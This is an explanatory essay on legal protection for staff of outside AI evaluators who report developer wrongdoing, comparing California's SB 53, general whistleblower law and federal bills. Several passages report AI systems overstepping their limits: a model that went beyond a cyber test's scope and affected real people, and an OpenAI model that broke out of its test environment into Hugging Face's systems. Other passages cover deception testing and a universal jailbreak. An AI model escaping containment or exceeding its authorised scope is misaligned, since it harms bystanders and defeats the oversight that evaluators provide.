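# Whistleblower protection for the staff of AI evaluation organizations

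## Who tests frontier AI models, and what counts as a protected disclosure

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and let some outsiders test them too. An evaluator is a private or governmental organization outside the developer that tests the developer's models or checks the developer's claims about their safety.

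Whistleblower protection law forbids punishing people for reporting wrongdoing or danger they discovered through their work. In AI, the discussion has mostly been about developers' own employees. An evaluator's employee can learn the same things without working for the developer, but it is much less clear whether the law would protect her if she reported them.

More people are likely to work as outside evaluators of AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on evaluators in September 2026, according to *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters story reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with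 external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that employs its own researchers and raises donations. It tests models and reviews the safety reports that developers write. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" to the company's information, but this access does not make the team's members Anthropic employees. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, which is sensible if the public is to believe their findings. But most employment law protections depend on the kinds of ties that this independence rules out.

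Apollo Research, a London organization founded in 2023 with philanthropic grants, also employs its own researchers. It became known for testing whether models deceive the people who operate them. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and Accenture, a commercial consulting firm. An evaluator's staff may therefore be paid from charitable donations or from consulting fees.

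Some testers do not work for such an organization. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI policy, reported that OpenAI has offered a bounty for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. Anyone who collects such a bounty is paid directly by the developer. Academics more often get free use of a model and no pay.

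Governments run evaluators too. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. Both are publicly funded, and their employees are covered by the separate law of government employment. Neither has a right to test models before release, so both depend on developers agreeing to give them access. When the UK institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version to confirm this, and Transformer pointed out that the company had no obligation to listen to the institute.

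One party can thus fund an evaluator while another controls its work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgment and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. It counts a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator controls, but credits from a provider count only partly, because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, a nonprofit like METR has its own money but depends on developers for what it needs most, access to the model. Developers give this access under an access agreement, a contract, paid or unpaid, that lets an evaluator test a model or see unpublished information.

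### What evaluators know and the public does not

The clearest example is a review that METR published on October 20, 2026. Anthropic had written a risk report in August in two versions, one internal and one public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes a long chapter to misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The chapter's argument rests on eight claims, including that the company would probably contain catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about. An appendix describes how the company monitors its internal use of models.

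Three METR researchers read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they were right, even a careful reader of the public report would have overrated the monitoring and had no way to find out.

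Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after hearing the company's comments, so there was no cover-up for anyone to report. Still, the public learned about the weaker monitoring only because Anthropic allowed it. If the company had used its veto, only a few people would have known, and they would have had no right to publish it.

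METR's next assessment was more in-depth. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and interviewed Anthropic's researchers about how much AI was speeding up their work. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to tell readers that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

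One difference between the public and private versions of the August report became public. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, though still by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This can fairly be called a difference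 of emphasis, but the published safety statement was still more reassuring than the unpublished one, and an outside evaluator had both.

Anthropic appears often here partly because it has frequently let METR write about it. METR's staff have also had access to other companies' confidential information. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk of AI agents acting against the company that runs them. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each could then decide which non-public evidence about itself could appear in the public report.

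Evaluators can also change a developer's account before a dispute becomes public. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It then published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, alongside the original. Sometimes evaluators publish unfavorable findings directly. On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which it was testing with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, had gone beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic responded in October with its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

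In all of these cases, the evaluator's management wanted to speak, and the developer either agreed or did not stop it. Whistleblower law matters when the developer says no or the evaluator's management prefers to keep quiet.

### Four parties where the law expects three

A protected disclosure is a report for which the law shields a person from punishment, based on who makes it, what it concerns and who receives it. Legislators wrote most of these laws for people like a nurse who tells a health inspector that her hospital falsifies its infection records. The hospital committed the wrong, holds the records and can dismiss her, so a rule against retaliation by the hospital addresses most of what she has to fear. If the hospital dismisses her anyway, a court may order it to take her back and pay her lost wages.

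A report from inside an evaluator involves four parties: the staff member, the evaluator that employs her, the developer whose conduct worries her, and the authority that receives the report. When staff report their own hospital, the hospital is both the employer and the suspected wrongdoer, but here those roles belong to separate organizations. The evaluator can dismiss her but has done nothing wrong. The developer, which may have done something wrong, controls the information but does not employ her.

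The developer has other ways to hurt her. It can sue her or her employer for breaking a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), discourage others in a small field from hiring her, or end her employer's access to its models, which would punish all her colleagues for what she did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told CalMatters that she hears from evaluators who watch what they say because they want developers to let them back in. An employer with no secret of its own to protect may therefore pressure her to keep quiet so that it doesn't lose access. An order to reinstate her would apply only to that employer, not to the developer.

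Many whistleblower laws protect internal reports to a supervisor as well as reports to a public authority. When a nurse reports her own employer, her supervisor works for the organization at fault. The word "internal" is awkward for an evaluator's employee who is worried about a developer, because her supervisor works for the evaluator. If she goes to the developer's safety team instead, she is reporting to people who don't manage her.

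In their research on evaluation, Adan and colleagues note, drawing on earlier work, that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that auditors lack protections. Their framework does not cover legal protection, which they leave for later research.

There is a serious case for caution about disclosure. Developers show evaluators sensitive material because they expect it to stay private. Anthropic credibly argues that some of this information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. If testers could publish whatever alarmed them, developers would probably show them less. The objection is much weaker against a confidential report to a regulator, which does not reveal the information to competitors, though how much weaker depends on how well the regulator keeps secrets.

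### Four questions to put to any law

A whistleblower law's coverage, the set of people it protects, may be limited to the developer's employees, include contractors, or extend to anyone with a working connection to the company. An evaluator's employee usually has no employment contract with the developer, so their protection depends heavily on how far coverage extends beyond people who have one.

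The reportable matter is the kind of wrongdoing or danger that someone can disclose with protection. Some laws require a suspected breach of a statute. That requirement works for the falsified infection records but less well for AI, because a developer can leave an alarming result out of a summary without clearly breaking any rule. A law that also covered serious danger to the public would protect disclosure of more of what evaluators find, but it would lead to harder arguments about how serious a danger has to be.

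The law also has to name a channel for reports, such as a supervisor, a regulator, an attorney general or an online tool. A person with a well-founded concern can lose protection by reporting it through the wrong channel, and disclosures to journalists are often unprotected.

The last question is what remedy the law provides, and against whom. Retaliation means any punishment for a disclosure, including dismissal, a lawsuit, blacklisting or loss of access. A law that binds only "the employer" covers the evaluation organization but not the developer. Even a law that binds the developer may offer only remedies for lost employment, which are of little use to someone who never worked for the developer.

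She needs a favorable answer to all four questions. Broad coverage doesn't help her if the danger she found is not reportable, and a proper report to the right regulator does little for her if the only party able to ruin the evaluation organization she works for is still free to do so.

### A test case

In a hypothetical case, an employee of a nonprofit evaluator in California tests a developer's newest model. Their organizations' access agreement involves no payment but contains a confidentiality clause. Among the unpublished material, she finds a test in which the model, with its safeguards on, gave substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer's published safety summary lists the other tests in the series but omits this one. She tells her supervisor, who raises it with the developer. The developer declines to change the summary and reminds the evaluator of the confidentiality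 clause. She now wants to tell a public authority.

In three variants of this case, the omitted result is the same but a different person finds it. The first person is a self-employed tester whom the developer pays directly. The second is an academic who tests the model for her own research, and the developer gives her free access but does not pay her. The third works for a government evaluator such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute.

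| Who finds the omission | Who pays her | Her link to the developer | What the developer could most easily do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of a nonprofit evaluator (main case) | The evaluator | Her employer's unpaid access agreement | End the evaluator's access, or sue over confidentiality |
| Self-employed tester | The developer | Her own paid contract | End the contract and offer no more work |
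| Unpaid academic | Her university, if anyone | Her own unpaid access agreement | Close her account |
| Employee of a government evaluator | The state | Her agency's arrangement with the developer | Turn down the agency's next request to test |

The self-employed tester is most like an ordinary worker, since she has a contract with the developer and is paid by it. The academic is least like one and may have no employer with a stake in the matter. The government employee works for the state, so reporting to "the authorities" could mean reporting to her own superiors.

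In this case, the developer might have broken the law by omitting the result, if a statute requires accurate summaries. It might also have defensibly decided that the test was badly designed. The employee would then have made an honest mistake, and she would need to know whether the law still protects her.

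## The view that the developer's own safety staff should be protected: California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It requires developers to publish information about catastrophic risks from their most powerful AI models and forbids them from punishing certain employees who report such risks. If a report is about a danger rather than a breach of the law, SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious AI incidents. Earlier drafts protected more people, possibly including some evaluators.

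### The case for narrow coverage

People who work on safety are probably the best judges of whether a risk is real. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organization LawAI, lists this as an advantage of the law's narrow coverage, because it should lead to better-informed reports. An engineer who runs biological tests can tell an alarming result from a badly designed experiment, which a colleague in sales who hears about the result probably can't. An attorney general's office with few AI specialists would struggle to tell an informed report from an uninformed one.

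Developers also worried about their trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi is vice president of political affairs at Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53. He told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi thought that the more people the law protected, the more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. The companies' worry evidently persuaded some of the bill's supporters too.

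The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts convened by Newsom published in June 2025, gives some support for caution. In a letter on SB 53, three business associations quoted its advice that specific details of vulnerabilities "should be disclosed carefully", after notice to the companies able to fix them. The letter appears in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 11 hearing. But according to the San Francisco Public Press, the report also recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees, for "stronger accountability benefits". It noted that a developer can do something risky without breaking any law, such as releasing a model without following its own safety policy.

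Wider coverage also costs money, since someone has to read the reports. California's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the bill as it stood on September 2. That estimate included handling incident reports from developers, which the final law sends to a different agency, so handling whistleblower reports alone would cost less.

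These arguments are good reasons to limit protection to people who understand the risks, but much weaker reasons to leave out evaluators. Evaluators' staff are few, they specialize in the dangers the law covers, and the developer has already shown them the information. A report to the Attorney General need not make that information public. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) exempts protected employees' reports from the state's public records law and requires the Attorney General to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. Legislators could have extended both safeguards to evaluators' reports.

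Whistleblower laws in other dangerous industries cover more kinds of workers than SB 53 does. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with the federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads, and found that the laws in all three industries protect contractors as well as employees.

### How outsiders dropped out of the bill

In 2024, Wiener wrote a more ambitious bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and forbidden them to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the bill would also have protected any employee, contractor, adviser or board member who reported a risk of serious harm. Newsom vetoed it that September. In the passages of his veto message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he objected that the bill focused on the largest and most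 expensive models and ignored how people used them, but he did not mention whistleblowers.

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The March 27 draft, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defined "employee" to include corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing or managing the risk. Including unpaid advisers was promising for evaluators who take no money from developers. But the bill was poorly drafted. It defined a contractor as a firm and its responsible officers, so it was unclear whether the firm's ordinary staff were protected. It also referred to "covered models", a term left over from SB 1047 that the new draft did not define.

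By July, the bill had a clause about outside organizations that provide a developer with goods or services for assessing or managing catastrophic risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis for a hearing on July 16. Under the clause, the developer could not use a contract or policy to stop such an organization, or its employees, from reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the bill's transparency rules to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. The clause would have covered many evaluators, but as the analysis describes it, it did not forbid retaliation, so a developer could still have ended an evaluator's access after a report. The clause is not in the law that Newsom signed.

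The September 2 version of the bill still protected "employees and contractors of large developers", according to the floor analysis. On September 5, in one of the last changes to the bill, the Assembly removed contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told its members that third parties "such as red-teamers or auditors" would therefore not have whistleblower protection. (Red-teamers attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses.) Legislators had also removed a requirement for developers to hire independent auditors from 2030.

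There was little public debate about this. In CalMatters' transcript of the September 11 hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener goes through the main amendments without mentioning contractors, and nobody asks about them. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed it the next day and the Senate accepted the changes on September 13.

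It is still unclear who asked for contractors to be removed from the bill. Adam Billen of Encode told the hearing that the final amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener to explain the amendments, he said he could not recall the details, and a spokesperson later declined to name the people involved. Gandhi's account of the companies' worries is the fullest explanation available, but it comes from only one participant.

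### What sections 1107 and 1107.1 protect

SB 53's whistleblower rules, in sections 1107 and 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, protect a "covered employee", which section 1107 defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". In the AGORA text, these incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model resulting in death or injury, and harmful theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

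LawAI points out that this definition could cover everyone at a developer who works on information security, since they guard against theft of the model weights, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide.

A covered employee can report that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules. In both cases she needs reasonable cause for her belief, but she does not have to be right.

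For a report of danger, the bar is high. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
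- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A risk does not count if it comes from information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

The March draft had set the figure at 100 people, so in this respect the bill became more generous. LawAI still worries that the test will deter people from reporting, because the harm from a new kind of AI risk is hard to calculate. It also notes that a threat to 49 people would seem to fall short. The business associations that opposed the bill also objected to the test. They argued that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk, and that existing law was clearer because it protected reports of illegal acts.

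The San Francisco Public Press goes further than LawAI and describes the law as offering almost no protection until harm has occurred. This seems to be a misreading. Most critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, but section 1107 uses the term "critical safety incident" to define which employees are covered. Those employees can report a danger before it causes harm.

A report that the developer broke the transparency rules need not meet any threshold of deaths or damage. Those rules require a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. They also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Someone who notices that a test result is missing may therefore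 find this kind of report easier to make.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone they answer to within the company, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. It does not expressly protect going to journalists or the public, even in an emergency. A large frontier developer must also set up an internal process for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform its directors and officers every quarter.

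Covered employees can also call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. LawAI criticizes the law for not requiring confidentiality in its external reporting channels. The criticism seems too harsh on the hotline, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

A covered employee can sue a developer that retaliates against her. She first has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the developer's action against her. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Shifting the burden helps the employee, who will rarely have direct evidence of her employer's motives.

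She can also ask for an injunction before the case is decided. The court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the injunction. If she wins, the court can order the developer to pay her legal fees. LawAI adds that she could recover damages, but the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A large frontier developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the transparency rules.

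### Which developers are bound

SB 53's whistleblower rules apply only to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The count includes later training that modifies the model, such as fine-tuning.

Outsiders often can't tell which companies qualify as frontier developers. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI from public information. Anthropic was not on its list, although the company had written to legislators that SB 53 would govern systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic".

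Being left off the list does not put Anthropic outside the law, because LawAI counted only companies that were publicly known to qualify.

Over time, the threshold may also miss some dangerous models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing power to make a model capable of catastrophic harm. SB 53 therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

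The computing threshold matters more for reports that a developer broke SB 53's transparency rules than for reports of danger. Wiener told the September hearing that the whistleblower protections apply to smaller models too. He was right about reports of danger, provided that the company is a frontier developer because of some other model, since Section 1107 defines catastrophic risk in terms of any "foundation model", a general-purpose model of any size. The transparency rules mostly cover models above the threshold, so a developer that publishes a misleading summary of a smaller model's risks may not have violated SB 53. An evaluator's employee may have no way to find out how much computing went into the model she is testing.

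### Could "an employee" work for an evaluator?

The definition of a covered employee does not specify the employer, so it could include someone at an evaluator whose entire job is assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. On a literal reading, section 1107.1 would forbid a frontier developer to retaliate against her even though she has never worked for it. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and the Legislature's findings describe whistleblower protections as a key means of increasing transparency.

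Other parts of section 1107.1 make this reading hard to defend. A developer must notify all covered employees of their rights. It can either post a notice in the workplaces it maintains and ensure that new and remote staff get an equivalent notice, or write to every covered employee once a year and get an acknowledgment from each. Either is simple for a company's own staff but strange for another organization's employees, whose names the developer may not know. The anonymous reporting process is also internal to the developer. And the rules on injunctions preserve the developer's right to discipline or dismiss a covered employee for unrelated conduct, which implies that the employee works for the developer.

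The bill's history supports the same reading. In July, legislators were considering a separate clause for the employees of outside organizations, which they would hardly have needed if "employee" already included them. They later removed contractors from the bill, and the committee told members in its analysis, before the final votes, that red-teamers and auditors would be unprotected. At the hearing, Wiener said the aim was to let someone who works at an AI lab speak up without fear of retribution from their employer. LawAI also concludes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation.

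A court would probably agree with LawAI. The evaluator's employee could argue that judges should follow a statute's words over a committee's commentary on it. That argument is strongest when the words are clear, but here the definition and the rest of the section support different readings.

She might instead argue that the developer is her joint employer, meaning that she legally works for both organizations. In *Martinez v. Combs* (2010), a case about farmworkers' minimum wages, the California Supreme Court held that a company can be an employer if it controls a person's wages, hours or working conditions, even if someone else hired her. An evaluator's employee who worked in the developer's offices on tasks its managers set might meet that test, if a court applied it to whistleblower law.

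Most evaluators' staff would find it difficult to show that a developer employs them. The farmworkers in *Martinez* lost their claim against the merchants who bought their employer's strawberries, although his business relied on the merchants' money. An evaluator's reliance on a developer for access would probably not be enough either. Evaluators are also meant to be independent of developers, and the more independent they are, the weaker their staff's claim.

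### The fallback: section 1102.5

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is more useful to an evaluator's employee. It covers employees in all industries, including those who work for nonprofits. An employer may not punish an employee for telling a government agency, or a person with authority over her, about something she has reasonable cause to believe violates the law.

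SB 53 leaves these rights in place for everyone, including people who are not covered employees. It also gives them more violations to report by prohibiting frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, Section 1102.5 does not protect a report about a danger that breaks no law.

An evaluator's employee would usually be reporting a violation by the developer rather than by her own employer. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), the California Court of Appeal read section 1102.5 as protecting reports of unlawful activity by third parties, such as contractors and other employees, as well as by the employer. In *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian, D.D.S., Inc.* (2015), it upheld a jury's verdict for a dental office worker who lost her job after telling the police that a colleague might have stolen her ring. Neither case involved a separate company in the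 position of an AI developer, but the section's wording does not limit who the lawbreaker can be.

The harder problem is that section 1102.5 restrains only a whistleblower's employer and anyone acting on the employer's behalf. An evaluator's employee can sue the evaluator if it fires her, but the section gives her no claim against a developer that ends the evaluator's access, because the developer is acting for itself.

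Section 1102.5 does not cover contractors because, like the rest of California's whistleblower law for workers, it is part of a code about employment. LawAI considers this a serious gap, since AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. It suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are really employees.

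Another part of the Labor Code, section 2775, might help testers hired as contractors. It presumes that a person paid for work is an employee unless the hiring company proves otherwise. The company must show, among other things, that it does not control how she does the work and that the work is outside its usual business. A developer that tests all its own models would have trouble showing the second. But the code exempts many professional and business-to-business contracts from this presumption, so a tester who runs a genuine consultancy may not benefit.

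### What New York does differently

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, covers independent contractors as well as employees. It also protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken the law. LawAI notes that a danger to one person can be enough, whereas California requires a danger to more than 50. When New York enacted a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, it kept section 740 as the protection for AI companies' staff, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

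An evaluator's employee could nevertheless be worse off under New York's law than under California's section 1102.5. Section 740 protects her for disclosing an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", and a developer that misleads the public is not her employer. A self-employed tester whom the developer pays directly does not have this problem, because the developer counts as her employer, so New York's law is better for her.

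### The test case in California

The employee in the test case wants to tell a public authority about the biological weapon test that the developer left out of its safety summary. The Attorney General is a suitable recipient under both SB 53 and section 1102.5.

If she worked on safety for the developer, she could report the model's help as a danger, provided she had reasonable cause to think it amounted to expert-level assistance and could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. She could also report the omission as a violation of the transparency rules, and sue the developer if it punished her. Because she works for an evaluator, she probably isn't a covered employee and has none of these rights under SB 53.

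Section 1102.5 can still protect her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the omission was illegal. A large frontier developer must summarize the results of the risk assessments it carries out under its published safety framework. Leaving out the most alarming result could breach that duty or make the summary materially misleading. The developer might answer that a summary need not mention every test, or that it left this one out in good faith because the test was badly designed. Even if the developer is right, she could keep her protection as long as her belief was reasonable.

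Her position is weaker if the developer trained the model with fewer than 10^26 operations. In that case, SB 53 may not have required an accurate summary of the model's risks, and she would have to point to another law that the developer seemed to have broken.

Even if section 1102.5 applies, it protects her only from her employer, the evaluator. The evaluator could not lawfully dismiss her for going to the Attorney General or raising the problem with her supervisor. The developer could still refuse to let the evaluator test its next model.

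She could also report to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 requires the office to give any member of the public a way to report a critical safety incident, so she would not need to be anyone's employee to use it. But this route carries no protection from retaliation of its own, and the office does not have to review reports from the public. Her result is also probably not a critical safety incident, because a model that helps with a weapon during a test has not yet harmed anyone. As LawAI points out, however, the office is a government agency. If she reported the omission to it as a violation of the law, section 1102.5 would protect her from retaliation by her own employer, just as it would if she told the Attorney General.

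The self-employed tester has no protection under either California law unless a court decides she is the developer's employee. She would then be better protected than the evaluator's employee, because she would probably be a covered employee and could enforce SB 53 against the developer itself. The unpaid academic can't rely on the presumption in section 2775, which applies only to paid work. If a California university employs her, section 1102.5 would prohibit the university from punishing her, but the developer could still close her account.

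Neither law is likely to protect staff at CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute. LawAI reads California's whistleblower rules as covering only employment contracts governed by California law, and these staff work for the US federal and UK governments.

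## The view that anyone paid for the work should be protected: the federal AI bills

In May 2025, while California's legislators were still working on SB 53, Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced a federal bill that would protect far more people than SB 53. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or AWPA, would bar employers from punishing an employee or independent contractor for reporting a breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to deal with a serious danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system. The person would not need to work in safety, and the bill would apply regardless of how much computing power had gone into the model. Protection depends on who pays the person, which for an evaluator's employee is usually the evaluator.

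Two proposals from June 2026 would do something similar. Grassley offered one as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and the other is a section of a House draft called the Great American AI Act.

### The sponsors' case

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill in the Senate. In a statement released by Sen. Coons's office (2025), Grassley said that "too many people working in AI feel they're unable to speak up" and that Congress needs whistleblowers to keep pace with the industry. He also objects to some AI companies' restrictive severance agreements and NDAs, which discourage current and former employees from coming forward, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. According to the same source, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it.

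The best-known example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how he risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the agreements that kept them quiet. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

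Federal law has this gap. The Whistleblower Protection Act lets government employees report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if nobody has broken the law, but it does not cover the private sector. Most federal protections for private employees concern particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against shareholders. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her.

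This argument applies to evaluators at least as well as to developers' own staff, since evaluators look for dangers that legislators may not have written rules about yet. LawAI makes the related point that often only the people who helped create a model know enough to identify its risks. It mentions safety evaluations and outside audits as other ways for governments to learn about those risks. But if the developer and the evaluator's management both want to keep a finding private, the government will learn about it only if someone on the evaluator's staff speaks up.

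Wide coverage also has drawbacks. The bill defines AI so broadly that it would bind banks and hospitals that use machine learning, as well as AI developers, and the Labor Department would have to handle their employees' complaints. It would also let someone take a developer's secrets to any member of Congress, without requiring the member to keep them private. SB 53, by contrast, keeps such reports out of public records. More staff could handle the extra complaints, but the risk of leaks is a more serious objection.

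### Who counts as an employer

The AWPA protects a "covered individual", which includes current and former employees and independent contractors. An employer is any person or organization that "pays any compensation" to such an individual for work and is engaged in commerce or in an activity affecting commerce. The employer can be any size and need not develop AI.

A nonprofit evaluator funded by donations almost certainly meets the bill's commerce condition. The bill covers any activity in which a labor dispute would hinder commerce, and it makes no exception for nonprofits. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, uses much the same definition and applies to nonprofits. *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997) concerned a different legal question, Maine's taxation of a nonprofit summer camp, but the US Supreme Court saw nothing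 in nonprofit status that prevents an organization from engaging in interstate commerce. An evaluator that rents computing power and tests products sold nationwide would have trouble arguing that it does not affect commerce.

The bill therefore treats the evaluator as the employer of its own staff. It could not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass an employee for a protected report. The developer is not her employer, because it doesn't pay her. This seems to be true even if the developer pays the evaluator for its tests, since the money goes to the organization and not to her. A consultant at a commercial testing firm would have no more protection from the developer than a researcher at a nonprofit that refuses the developer's money.

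She might still argue that the bill binds the developer. A developer is an employer because it pays its own staff, and the bill forbids any employer to punish "a covered individual", directly or indirectly. It does not require the individual to work for that employer. In *Sibley Memorial Hospital v. Wilson* (1973), a federal appeals court similarly held that Title VII could apply to a hospital accused of keeping a male nurse from working for female patients, although the patients would have employed him. On that reasoning, a developer that pressed an evaluator to dismiss her might have "indirectly" discharged her.

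That argument would probably fail. The remedies, such as reinstatement and back pay, make most sense against an organization that paid her. Sayidali and colleagues also read the federal bills as covering only the people a company pays, which they consider one of the bills' main gaps. Even if a court accepted her argument, the bill would not protect her if the developer ended her access, which is what evaluators have most reason to fear. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms and conditions of a person's work, and ending an evaluator's access does not change the terms of anyone's employment.

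The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that Koch founded, wants Congress to change the definition. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would add everyone who has access to a system under a written agreement.

### What a person could report

An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could allow someone to acquire a state-of-the-art AI system by theft or other means. A lapse counts even if it breaks no law and has not led to a theft. It can also be another organization's, so an evaluator's employee could report that a developer was guarding its model weights badly. A jailbreak that makes a model give dangerous answers would not usually qualify, because the person using it doesn't acquire the model.

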